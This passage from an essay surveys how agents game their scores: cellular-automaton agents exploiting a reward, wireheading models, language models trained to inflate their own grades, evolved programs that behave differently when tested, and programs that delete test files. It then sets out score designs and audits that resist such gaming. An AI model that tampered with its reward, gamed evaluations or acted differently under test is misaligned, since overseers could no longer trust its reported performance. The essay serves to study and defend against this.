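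An agent's strategy lists, for each count from 0 to 9, the probability that the agent will make the middle cell live. To learn, the agent flips the middle cell and counts again at the next step. It becomes more likely to repeat that action at the original count if the new count is closer to the target, and less likely if the new count is farther away.

| Rule of the world | Target density | What happened |
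|---|---|---|
| Cells keep whatever state they have | Various | The agents came close to the target |
| As above, but a cell with no live neighbours flips | 0.6 | The agents came close to the target |
| The same rule | 0 | Density fell to about 0.3 |
| Life | 0.01 to 0.03 | Every cell died |
| Life | 1 | Density reached about 0.06 |

Under the second rule, the density never settles below about 0.38 without agents, so 20 agents on a grid of 100 by 100 cells pushed it only slightly below that. In Life, the density settles below about 0.03 without agents. Even targets in that range failed, and the agents did best when they aimed to make every cell live, which is impossible.

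Bagnoli and colleagues tested only a learner that judges each action by its effect one step later, so their experiment doesn't support their broader conclusion that the task becomes impossible when the world has active dynamics of its own. A lone live cell in an empty part of a Life grid dies at once, so this learner sees no difference between placing a cell and doing nothing, and never learns what to do there. A planner that started with an empty grid could reach a density of 0.03 by placing one block in about every 133 cells and leaving the blocks alone. To make each block, it would have to place four cells together, even though each cell would look useless alone.

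These agents also stood outside the automaton, so the rule couldn't damage them or slow them down. Still, the results show that control is easy where cells keep whatever an agent writes and hard where the rule quickly changes it. A score stored on the grid is therefore easy for an agent to control, because its register has to keep its value. The designer makes the register behave like the first rule in the table, even though the rest of the grid follows Life.

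### Meeting the letter of the score

An agent can get an undeserved score by doing what the score's wording rewards, by tampering with the register or its inputs, or by changing what it perceives. These methods require different amounts of prediction.

An agent may be able to satisfy the literal wording of its score without predicting anything. *What would flourishing look like in Conway's Game of Life?* considers a learning agent that can change some cells and earns points for the total number of live cells. A single glider gun, which doesn't sense or forecast anything, raises this score without limit. It adds five live cells every 30 steps, so after 30,000 steps there are 5,000 more of them, all in gliders drifting through empty space. A score for density can be gamed too, since the agent could fill the space with unchanging stripes.

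Searches find such solutions too. In their student project, *Evolving Novel Cellular Automaton Seeds Using Computational Pattern Producing Networks (CPPN)*, Wolper and Abraham evolved starting patterns for Life and rewarded those that lasted a long time. The search quickly produced trivial combinations of still and blinking objects. A block lasts for ever, so it gets the full reward. The patterns became interesting only when the search rewarded novelty instead.

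Some scores take more foresight to game than others. The pattern in the opening example needs only arithmetic to calculate when its own shots will arrive. But if the score depends on one cell in a crowded area at step 1,000, cheating may require the same forecast as honest work, in which case a limit on prediction would stop both.

The best-documented case in a cellular automaton comes from *Carle's Game* (Davis, 2021), which introduces an environment called CARLE that can run any of 262,144 Life-like rules. By default, the agent sees a 128 by 128 grid whose opposite edges are joined, and it can flip cells in the central 64 by 64 area. If it flips every cell in that area at once, the environment clears the whole grid.

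Davis wanted agents to rediscover gliders and other moving objects, so one reward measures how far the centre of mass of all live cells (their average position) moves at each step. The calculation treats every cell inside the central area as if it were at the exact centre. This stops the agent from earning points by rearranging cells there, but it also makes the centre of mass jump when a live cell first appears outside that area.

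Agents that could act throughout the run found three ways to exploit this:

- In the wave exploit, the agent switches on a line of cells at the edge of the central area. The line moves outwards, much like the row of 201 live cells described earlier.
- In the boundary exploit, the agent keeps disturbing cells near the edge, so that live cells flicker on and off just outside it.
- In the reset exploit, the agent clears the grid, which returns the centre of mass to the middle in a single step.

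If the centre of mass is 40 cells from the middle, a reset moves it 40 cells at once, while a glider would take about 113 steps to travel that far. Davis found that waves and resets together could earn an average reward about ten times that of an ordinary Life glider.

HARLI, the agent that combined them, is a small network that changes its own connections as it runs, using a rule shaped by evolutionary search. According to *The Control Problem, etc*, one such policy evolved under four Life-like rules and also worked in Life, which the search had never used. The exploit worked under all five rules, although the familiar spaceships don't. It was more robust than the behaviour Davis wanted because it needs only the reset command and the birth of a cell next to three live ones, which all five rules share.

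HARLI's search tried many policies and kept those with high rewards, so nothing in it had to predict the grid. As Davis points out, the agents interact with the automaton but "are not of it". A pattern made of cells has no reset command. A signal from the middle of a 64-by-64-cell area would take about 32 steps to reach the edge, and the pattern would then have to clear whatever was there. Another of Davis's agents was more like a pattern in the grid, because it could set cells only once, at the start. It couldn't use resets or keep disturbing the edge, but it still found patterns that produce gliders.

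### Changing the register or its inputs

If a register is 40 cells from the agent along a diagonal, a glider reaches it in 160 steps. The agent knows where the register is, because the designer put it there, and it chooses when to fire. It only has to predict that the path will stay clear and what the collision will do. The designer may have already worked out the collision before the run, by trying many shots outside the grid and keeping a pattern whose shot raises the total. The agent could also fire along different lanes and watch the total, though a bad shot might break the counting circuit.

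Honest protection takes far more knowledge and calculation than tampering, as earlier sections showed. An agent with limited sensing and computing power may therefore be unable to earn its points honestly but still able to tamper.

Africa and Ting give a short proof that an agent may not need to look ahead at all. Rewards in their model lie between 0 and 1. One action always produces the full reward, whatever state the world is in, and honest work earns at most *r* per step, where *r* is below 1. The agent multiplies each later reward by another factor of γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1. If it cheats at every step, it gets

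1 + γ + γ² + … = 1 / (1 − γ)

If it works honestly for one step and cheats afterwards, it gets at most

*r* + γ / (1 − γ)

Cheating from the start is better by at least 1 − *r*. The discount γ cancels out, so an agent that cares only about its next reward has as much reason to cheat as one that plans far ahead.

The proof assumes that cheating brings an immediate reward. In Life, the glider takes 160 steps to reach the register. If γ is 0.99, a reward that arrives after 160 steps is worth only about a fifth as much as an immediate one. If γ is 0.9, it is worth almost nothing. An agent that has to give up honest points to fire the glider therefore needs to look ahead at least as far as the resulting reward. This is still much less demanding than forecasting the whole grid, and the delay is shorter when the register is closer.

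Africa and Ting tested the prediction on two language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The models classified film reviews as positive or negative, did single-digit arithmetic and summarised news articles in one sentence. Each training run had 500 rounds, and in each round the training method made outputs more likely if they earned more reward than the recent average. The runs differed in where the reward came from:

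- In the control condition, the model answered and received an outside measure of quality as its reward.
- In the honest condition, it also graded its own answer, but the grade had no effect on the reward.
- In the self-grade condition, its own grade was the reward.

When Llama graded its own summaries for reward, the reward rose to about 0.95 while the measured quality stayed near 0.05. In the control condition, quality was about 0.20. Africa and Ting also found that the average grade for summaries exceeded the average quality by about 0.92 in the self-grade condition and 0.55 in the honest condition, where grades did not affect the reward. The model was therefore already overconfident without that incentive, and letting it control the reward added about 0.37. Grades were much less inflated on the review task, by around 0.20 with self-grading, perhaps because its right answers are clearer.

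Mistral got about 75% of the arithmetic right even while it inflated its grades. An agent on a grid could likewise protect a patch properly and also add unearned points to the register, so good work doesn't prove that a score is deserved.

The experiment shows that models can learn through trial and error alone to tamper with their grades in the simplest way, by writing down a high number. The training only had to reinforce high grades after they appeared. Because the experiment used two small models and only this form of tampering, it can't show how often larger models would find less direct methods.

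### Changing what the agent perceives

A third way for an agent to get an undeserved score is to change its own observations instead of the outside world. Researchers use the term wireheading for this and other interference with an agent's reward machinery. The term comes from experiments in which rats with electrodes in their brains kept stimulating themselves. The standard model of this self-deception is Ring and Orseau's delusion box, described earlier.

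Each of the agent's actions combines an ordinary action in the world behind the box, called the inner world, with a small program for the box to run. At first, the box passes every observation on unchanged. The inner world can't read the program, so nothing there reacts to the deception.

Ring and Orseau compare four agents that plan equally well but earn points for different things.

| Agent | What earns points | Does it use the box? |
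|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | A reward signal among its observations | Yes, to set the signal to its maximum |
| Goal-seeking | Seeing evidence that it has reached a goal, the sooner the better | Yes, to show itself that evidence |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct forecasts of its next observation | Yes, to make its observations simple |
| Knowledge-seeking | Observations that rule out possible worlds | Not consistently |

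The reinforcement-learning agent switches once it assigns a high enough probability to the box existing, as the formula in an earlier section showed. The goal-seeking agent can need much less evidence, because the points it gets for success halve with every step of delay. If the box can display a convincing success after 3 steps and real success takes 10, using the box earns 2⁷ = 128 times as many points. The agent will therefore use the box by the time it assigns more than a 1 in 128 probability to the box existing.

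The prediction-seeking agent can use the box to avoid errors. Each wrong forecast rules out at least half of the worlds it still thought possible, weighted by the probability it gave them. If it initially gave worlds with a box a total probability of one in a thousand, it can learn that it lives in one of them after about 10 errors. Learning every detail of a complicated inner world might take hundreds more errors, which the agent avoids by using the box.

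The earlier argument about the knowledge-seeking agent covers only an ideal version that already knows which world it is in, but Ring and Orseau expect a learning version to behave much the same way. They argue for most of these results rather than prove them, and the agents are not computable. The arguments show what such agents would have reason to do, but not that any pattern of cells could do it.

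A pattern in Life that walls off its sensors, as described earlier, needs almost no foresight, because its sensor readings become easy to predict.

### Experiments with agents that can rewrite their rewards

Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019), in *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, worked out which parts of an agent are worth tampering with and tested some of them. They call an agent partially embedded if its actions can affect some of its own parts, such as its reward signal, as well as the state of the world.

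Their diagrams show what affects what, including six points where an agent could interfere. It could change the reward signal or the function that produces it, the observation signal or its function, or its beliefs about the world or the procedure that updates them. Which changes increase the reward depends on how the designer calculates it. If the reward comes directly from the state of the world, changing observations gains nothing. If it comes from observations, the agent has a reason to falsify them. If it comes from beliefs, the agent may have a reason to edit its memory. A cleaning robot, for example, might store the belief that the room is clean instead of cleaning it.

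The experiments used square grid worlds between 7 and 20 cells wide. An agent moved between empty tiles, lost points for moving and for hitting walls, and earned a reward with some fixed probability when it stood on a dispenser. It knew the layout from the start, except for the dispenser's location. The agent was a computable approximation of AIXI that planned by simulating many possible sequences of moves. Each world also contained a blue tile, which altered the agent when it stepped there:

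- One version set every later reward signal to about 10¹⁶, the largest whole number the program could reliably handle.
- Another changed the reward function so that every state paid the maximum.
- A third replaced all later observations with a view of reward dispensers on every side.
- The last changed the observation function so that every location looked like a dispenser.

Majha and colleagues report that the agents chose the blue tile in all four versions, but not in every run. The agents sometimes failed to find the opportunity when computing power was limited, but took it consistently when the planner looked far enough ahead. Better foresight led to more tampering here, though the agent needed only enough foresight to plan a route to the tile.

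The evidence is weaker than the list of versions suggests. The paper gives no success rates, and the experiments left out belief tampering. The designers also built the opportunity into the world as a single blue tile and ran the agent's planner safely outside the grid. In Life, the agent would have to build its own version of that tile or find one by accident.

### Keeping an undeserved score

An agent may need little foresight to tamper with its reward, but it can need much more to keep the benefits. Ring and Orseau studied this by storing the agent's program in the world, where events can alter it. In one simple case, the program is either the original reinforcement-learning agent or a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and sets the box to show a reward of 0. The original agent sets the box to show a reward of 1, so it earns full reward exactly when its program is intact. Its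 best strategy is therefore the same as that of an agent whose only goal is to survive.

Such an agent still has good reason to predict threats, even though it no longer pursues its task. Whether it can do so depends on how it deceives itself. The reinforcement-learning agent has to replace only the reward signal, so it can still watch the world for danger. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents generally have to replace everything they observe, so they can no longer see threats. Ring and Orseau suggest that the goal-seeking agent might first make itself safe, by hiding or removing threats, and only then use the box.

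A pattern in Life faces the same choice. It can block its sensors to get a perfect forecasting record, but then it can't detect the glider that will destroy it. Its sensors can keep working if it raises only the score stored in its register.

The timing of the score also affects how much the pattern must foresee. If the score adds points at every step, a pattern that tampers early has to protect itself and the register for the rest of the run. If the designer reads the register only once, at step 1,000, the pattern can wait until step 980 to fire a glider at a register three cells away along a diagonal. The glider arrives 12 steps later, which leaves eight for the register to change, so the pattern has to forecast only the last 20 steps. If the gun and the register lie at least 20 cells inside the pattern, nothing still outside at step 980 can reach them before the reading.

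## Designing a score that foresight does not defeat

If a program outside the grid counts the points, as in the heart example, no glider can change the total directly. But this protects only the total, not the data used to compute it. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers who evolve programs and simulated creatures, describes such a failure in GenProg, a system that repairs faulty programs by mutating them and keeping the versions that pass more tests. An outside test compared each program's output with correct answers stored in text files. One evolved program deleted the files, and the test then gave perfect scores to that program and all its competitors.

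Outside scoring can't correct a bad definition of success either. In another GenProg experiment, the tests checked whether a program's output was in sorted order. Evolution produced a program that always returned an empty list, which has nothing out of order. The CARLE agents that earned points by clearing their grid also had an outside scorer.

### Hiding and varying the starting state

A pattern can't store the right moves for a world if neither it nor its designer knows how that world starts. The score's designer can therefore randomize the surroundings for each run, so that the pattern has to learn about them through its sensors.

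But everything the pattern could exploit has to vary. In one experiment from the same collection, simulated agents had to learn during their lifetimes which objects were food and which were poison. The researchers changed the edible objects in every generation but always alternated food and poison. The networks that evolved had almost no connections and ignored most of what they sensed. They ate after a punishment and abstained after a reward. The researchers solved the problem by randomising the order.

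The number of different starts matters too. *The NetHack Learning Environment* (2020) trained agents on the dungeon game NetHack, which generates a new dungeon from a starting number called a seed. Agents trained on few seeds did well on those and poorly on 100 others. The gap was small only when agents trained on at least 1,000 seeds.

Varying the start still leaves the rest of the run deterministic. If there are 30 possible starts and the agent can recognise each from its first observation, it needs 30 memorised plans instead of one.

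### Adding chance: the Brute and sticky actions

An agent can raise its score in a deterministic Atari game by memorising sequences of actions. The Arcade Learning Environment, a platform for testing agents on dozens of Atari 2600 games, originally started each game in the same state and always responded to the same actions in the same way. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) describes an algorithm called the Brute that exploits this. It stores every sequence of actions it has tried, along with the resulting observations, as a branch of a tree. Because the game never varies, one trial of a branch gives its exact score. The Brute then follows the best branch so far, occasionally taking a random action to look for a better one.

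Bellemare and colleagues had reported in 2015 that the Brute beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games. It has no skill that would survive a small disturbance, so Machado and colleagues introduced one. Under "sticky actions", the game ignores the agent's choice at each frame with probability 0.25 and repeats the previous action. They let the Brute learn from scratch in both versions of five games, alongside DQN, a standard learning algorithm that chooses actions from what is on the screen. These are average scores from the last 100 games of training:

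| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

The Brute lost about 96% of its score in Asterix and 90% in Space Invaders, the two games where it had beaten DQN. A third algorithm, which also responds to the screen, lost at most about a fifth of its score in any game.

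A short calculation shows why. Suppose a memorised plan contains 40 changes of action that must each take effect at once. Each does so with probability 0.75, so the whole plan survives with probability

0.75⁴⁰ ≈ 0.00001

or about 1 in 100,000. If each change could be one frame late without harm, it would fail only when the game repeated the old action twice in a row, which has a probability of 1/16. The plan would then survive about 7.6% of the time. Sticky actions therefore punish plans that need exact timing, and they punish a loose plan much less.

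Machado and colleagues compared several alternatives. Starting with a random number of idle frames has no effect in Freeway, and Brute-like methods still do well with it in other games. Starting from positions reached by human players has the same weakness. Replacing some actions with random ones can make a careful agent fail, for example by moving it off the pyramid in Q\*bert. With sticky actions, an agent near the edge can stop early and will probably be safe.

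Later work largely adopted sticky actions. *Dopamine* (2018), a software framework for such experiments, turned them on by default after tests showed that they usually lower scores but leave the stronger of two learning algorithms ahead. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) used them in all its experiments. According to the Farama Foundation's *Environment Specifications*, the platform's default probability is 0.25 because human testers noticed no lag at that value but did at higher ones. However, the Farama Foundation also documents an older family of environments, labelled v4, in which the probability is zero, so a high score there may still come from memory.

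Adding randomness to a world doesn't stop an agent from gaming its score in ways that need no precise timing. Machado and colleagues note that some Atari agents maximise their scores by circling through small rewards and ignoring the main goal. Randomly repeating an occasional action hardly disturbs such a loop.

### Why pseudo-random numbers are weaker than chance

Life has no chance events. A designer who wants some must change cells from outside during the run, and then the rule alone no longer determines the future. The alternative is a pseudo-random generator, a circuit that produces numbers that look random. The generator stores a state *s*. One fixed function computes the next state from *s*, and another computes an output. An agent that knows both functions and reads *s* once can therefore calculate every later output.

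An agent may be able to work out the generator's state without reading it. Suppose the generator has 2³² possible states, about 4.3 billion, and the agent sees events that depend on the generator's outputs. Each yes-or-no event with even odds rules out about half of the remaining states, so around 32 such events are enough to identify the right one.

NetHackWiki's *Random number generator* reports that in 2009 a NetHack player called Adeon worked out the position of a public server's random number generator and used it to get unlimited wishes from a fountain. The server had seeded the generator with the current time in seconds. Its operators switched to an unpredictable seed and began to replace the generator's state at intervals with randomness from outside the program, such as the timing of keystrokes.

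*SWAGGINZZZ*, by a team including pellsson, later showed that an unpredictable seed isn't enough if there are too few possible seeds. The team chose a character that starts with many random possessions, including between 1 and 1,000 gold pieces. It calculated the starting possessions for all 2³² seeds in advance and sorted them into a table of about 100 GB. Finding the seed then took at most 32 lookups.

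The team's bot also controlled what the generator did next. Walking into a wall used up a random number but no game time. The bot tried each stage of the game on a private copy, and if the attempt failed, it walked into a wall and tried again with the next number. It finished the game in 2,087 turns and 7 minutes 15 seconds. pellsson says the game got a new seed each time someone started or reloaded it, so the team couldn't save a game, perfect its moves offline and then continue. A new seed mid-run would also have made the seed the team had recovered useless.

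On a Life grid, the generator's state is a group of cells, which a passing glider might read or alter. The designer has to put the generator out of the agent's reach, give it far more than 2³² states and let it advance on a fixed clock, so that the agent can't choose when numbers are drawn. If the circuit can produce a number in 50 steps but the world uses one only every 1,000 steps, an agent with a copy could calculate the next 20 numbers between two uses. If the generator never pauses, a copy can only keep pace with it. To get ahead, the agent would need a formula that skips steps, like the one for Rule 90, whose output also looks random.

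### Keeping some test worlds private

A designer who tries millions of patterns on the same worlds will select those that happen to suit these worlds, even if a pattern can't recognise the world it is in. Testing the selected patterns on private worlds, which play no part in the search, reveals this. The check fails if a pattern can tell a test from ordinary running.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* describes this happening in Avida, a system in which small self-copying programs mutate and compete. Programs could copy themselves faster by performing certain tasks. The researcher Charles Ofria wanted to study how programs evolve to withstand harmful mutations, without interference from mutations that speed up copying. He therefore paused the system at every mutation, measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment and removed any mutant that was faster than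 its parent.

Copying rates stayed constant at first and then began to rise. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the programs had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs, so they looked harmless in the test but copied quickly outside it.

Ofria then drew the test inputs from the same random distribution as the ordinary ones. This helped, but the rates kept rising. Programs now performed the useful tasks only some of the time, at random. A program that performed a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and its surviving descendants could then benefit from the task outside the test.

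More tests would have caught more of these programs, though not all. A program that performs the task half the time, and fails a test whenever it does, passes ten independent tests about once in 1,000 attempts. One that performs it 5% of the time passes all ten about 60% of the time, although it gains less from the task.

Ofria finally solved the problem by dropping the separate test and tracking copying rates along each line of descent in the real environment. He removed any program as soon as it would have out-copied its ancestors. The earlier removals, based on the separate test, had selected for programs that behaved differently when tested, though no program predicted anything or planned to deceive the test. A score that measures ordinary behaviour is therefore safer than one that relies on a test programs can recognise.

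*Memory or a Clock?* (Reveron-Fonseca, 2026) shows how strictly a designer can handle private worlds. It examined a small grid world where a learning agent with memory beat one without by 25 percentage points. The agents saw only part of the map, so memory was the natural explanation. Reveron-Fonseca built 64 new maps, compared their physical layouts with all 192 earlier maps to exclude duplicates, and fixed the analysis before opening them. The software blocked anyone from opening the set again for a different analysis.

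On these maps, an agent without memory scored within 3.3 points of a same-sized agent with memory once it was told the time step. Each attempt ended after 32 steps and the reward shrank with time, so knowing the time helped by itself. Testing only on private maps would have confirmed the gap without showing that most of it came from knowing the time. Reveron-Fonseca found this only by also testing agents that had one of the suspected advantages but not the other.

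The choice of private worlds can also mislead. *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (2026) tested the same trained agents on three random draws of levels from a video game. For one comparison, the p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if only luck were involved, ranged from 0.028 to 0.27. Whether researchers reported a real difference would have depended on which draw they used. The designer should therefore fix the draws and the statistical test before seeing any results.

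### Limiting computation and protecting the score's cells

A limit on computing steps per world step can stop an agent from simulating its future in time to use the result. Suppose the agent gets 1,000 computing steps for every world step, and simulating one world step takes 10,000. A forecast 100 steps ahead then takes 1,000 world steps and arrives 900 steps late. With 100,000 computing steps per world step, the same forecast would take 10 world steps and arrive 90 steps early. Agents built from cells in Life already have such a limit because their circuits run on the world's clock, but a designer who runs agents outside the grid has to set one.

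The limit must count the right thing. When researchers capped the processor time that GenProg's programs could use, evolution produced programs that slept forever and so used no processor time. A limit in world steps would have caught them. However, the agent could still use formulas and stored results, which are often enough for simple cheating.

Finally, the designer can **make the scoring region unwritable**. In Life this requires changing the world, because every cell responds to its neighbours. The designer can surround a register with defences, but a large enough disturbance may break them. Adding a special kind of cell that ignores gliders would protect the stored number, but the sensors and counting circuit must still respond to the grid to count anything, so the agent can still trigger them with events it causes.

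### Botworld

Botworld's rules include several of these protections. MIRI, a research institute for AI theory, released Botworld in 2014 as a cellular automaton for studying agents whose computation is part of their world. Its squares hold robots and objects instead of single live cells. A robot has a frame, a processor, memory registers and the items it carries. It can move, lift or drop items, inspect or destroy another robot in its square, or build a new robot from parts.

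In the source code published in *Illiterate Botworld* (Soares, 2014), a function outside the grid computes a player's score by adding up the value of the items carried by the robots in that player's home square. No robot can change that function, and no command creates valuable cargo. A robot can raise the score only by getting cargo carried into the square, even if a rival's robot carries it.

The processor's speed sets how many instructions a robot executes per world step, so the designer can choose how much it can calculate. But a robot that finds a faster processor can build a new robot around it, so the limit isn't permanent. Shields keep a robot's insides from being inspected or destroyed, as long as it has at least as many shields as there are attacks on it in that step. Each attack uses up one shield, so a robot with one shield is safe from one attacker but not from two attacking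 in the same step.

Botworld therefore rules out direct tampering with the total, but a robot can still affect it by reading another robot's program, predicting its moves and exploiting them. MIRI designed Botworld partly to set problems in which one agent simulates another and acts on the result. *Exploring Botworld* describes it as a tool for explaining how different agent designs fail, and says its makers had no plans for a programming contest. One of the supplied games lasts a single step. Each of two robots holds an item worth $1 to its own player and $2 to the other, and decides whether to carry it into the other's home square. Such a game shows clearly what a given agent does, but not how well an agent would forecast a large and unfamiliar world.

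### A test world that pays in dollars

*Creating Environments to Design and Test Embedded Agents* proposes a simpler world, based on the programming game Core War, in which programs fight inside one shared computer memory. The memory is a ring of slots. An agent is a pointer that moves through the slots and executes the instructions in them, so its code is as exposed as the rest of the memory. Some slots contain dollars, and the agent's score is the number it collects. The post suggests publishing some environments for practice and keeping others private for the final scoring.

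Many of the problems its author wants to set need a reliable predictor, called Omega, which reads an agent's code and responds to what the agent is going to do. Omega is also made of memory slots, so an agent could overwrite it and choose what Omega predicts about it. The author considers putting Omega in a read-only zone, or giving it ten turns for each of the agent's. The author also considers limiting how far an instruction can reach, so that Omega can build a wall around itself.

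Ten turns may not be enough. Omega could copy the agent's code and run it directly, which would put it well ahead of the original, but the running copy could then alter Omega, take the money or never stop. To prevent this, Omega would have to check each instruction before carrying it out. If the checks took more than nine turns per instruction, the prediction would fall behind the agent. The author admits having no solution for running the copy safely and suggests placing Omega outside the world or declaring interference against the spirit of the game. An outside predictor is the better choice for a test, but the world would then no longer show how an embedded predictor could protect itself.

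One commenter objected that collecting dollars requires a fixed boundary around each agent, which an embedded agent isn't supposed to have, and proposed instead scoring agents by how many of some object, a "rube", exist in the world. The discussion then turned to "rube hacking", since the designer might spend all their effort on stopping agents from producing rubes too easily. One suggestion was to let agents paint existing money in their own colour, with each piece paintable only once, so that ten pieces could never earn more than ten points. Another was a counter in the world that only a collected token could change, though its proposer found this somewhat artificial.

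Under the proposal, agents can't create money, and every instruction has to respect that rule. Each slot has a marker that shows whether it contains money. If the copying instruction copied the marker along with the slot's number, a loop of two instructions could create unlimited dollars. The author mainly feared that only blind search would find successful agents and that nobody would understand them. It would be especially hard to show from their code that such agents weren't gaming the score, so the designer would have to test what they do.

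### Auditing the heart

Suppose a search finds a 100-by-100-cell pattern, with its two-by-two heart in the middle, that scores a perfect 1.00 over 1,000 steps in Orseau and Ring's heart-survival world. A bare block already scored 0.92 in the earlier version, where most worlds were empty.

The designer therefore puts a glider in every world. It starts *d* cells from the heart on one of the four diagonals, with *d* from 50 to 200, and arrives after about 4*d* steps. The 151 distances and four directions make 604 worlds. A bare block now survives for 500 steps on average and scores 0.50. The search may use 20 of these worlds, and the designer draws 100 of the others as a private set.

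Before testing the pattern, the designer tests a control with no sensors, only the heart and one eater on each diagonal. The eaters work no matter when the glider arrives, so this control scores 1.00 in all 604 worlds, and no score in this test can demonstrate foresight. The designer therefore has to vary the glider's path as well, using all the neighbouring lanes on which a hit destroys the heart. A larger screen of eaters might cover those lanes too, so the designer also keeps the best fixed defence they can build in the audit as a control.

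The pattern cannot respond to a glider until the glider's influence reaches it. A glider that starts 200 cells away reaches the corner of the square at about step 600, and its influence needs another 50 steps to reach the centre. The designer runs this world twice, with and without the glider. If the pattern has sent nothing out to meet the glider, the cells at the centre must be identical in both runs until about step 650. A defensive shot that leaves the centre at step 640 will therefore appear in both runs. It may still stop the glider, but the glider did not trigger it.

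The same distances limit what the pattern can compute. With the fast diagonal wire described earlier, a sentinel at the corner gives 125 steps of warning. If a barrier needs 20 steps to move into place, 105 remain for calculation. That is enough for a circuit that links each sensor to the right barrier, but far too little for a simulation built from metapixels. To check for stored answers, the designer can place an R-pentomino outside the square and find out where its gliders go. If the pattern guards a glider's lane before that glider has formed, the designer can change one cell of the R-pentomino so that the glider takes another lane. If the pattern still guards the old lane, it was using a stored result that fitted the original world.

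Some worlds may contain an opponent the pattern can't beat. Suppose that in 5 of the 100 private worlds, a gun watches which of two lanes the pattern blocks and fires down the other, destroying the heart at step 400. If the pattern can block only one lane at a time, the highest possible average is

(95 × 1.00 + 5 × 0.40) / 100 = 0.97

An average of 0.97 is then a perfect result, and the missing 0.03 is not due to any lack of ability in the pattern. A higher average would mean that the pattern had found another way to survive, such as destroying the gun, or had interfered with the scoring.

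The pattern may also influence whether an attack happens. For example, a distant gun might fire only if a regular stream of ships from the pattern stops. A pattern that keeps sending ships then makes its own forecast of "no attack" come true. The designer can detect this by blocking the stream outside the square and checking whether an attack follows. The designer's intended score, *w*, must specify before the run whether keeping the gun from firing counts as protection.

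If the designer wants a living defender and not just a surviving block, they can measure how much of the score is undeserved. At steps 100, 200 and so on up to 1,000, the designer copies the grid, sends a new glider at the heart in the copy and runs the copy for another 400 steps. The pattern can't detect these tests beforehand because the original run continues without them. The deserved score is the share of the ten copies in which the heart survives, and the undeserved part is the ordinary score minus the deserved score. If the heart outlasts its defenses, so that the ordinary score is 1.00 but the heart survives in only three copies, the deserved score is 0.30 and the undeserved part is 0.70.

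If the designer also keeps the total in a register on the grid, the outside count checks it directly. Suppose the register reads 1,000 and the outside program counted 640 steps with an intact heart. The extra 360 points come from tampering or a broken counter, and repeating the run with the counter out of range of the pattern's guns would help distinguish the two. To test whether foresight was responsible, the designer disables the forecasting circuit and runs the same world again. If the extra points disappear, the pattern could not get them without its forecast. If they remain, a fixed shot was enough, and the search probably selected the pattern for that shot.

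The designer tests patterns on the private worlds last, and only once. Rerunning a Life world always gives the same result, so chance enters only through which worlds the designer drew. For a bare block, the average over 100 such worlds will usually lie within about 0.035 of 0.50. If a pattern scores 0.98 on the 20 search worlds and 0.52 on the private ones, almost none of its advantage therefore carries over to new worlds. If it scores 0.95 on the private worlds and the best fixed defence scores 0.70, it has a useful advantage over fixed defences. If its score then falls to 0.70 when the designer disables the forecasting circuit, that advantage comes from foresight, and the designer can check the copied grids to see whether the pattern used it to defend the heart.
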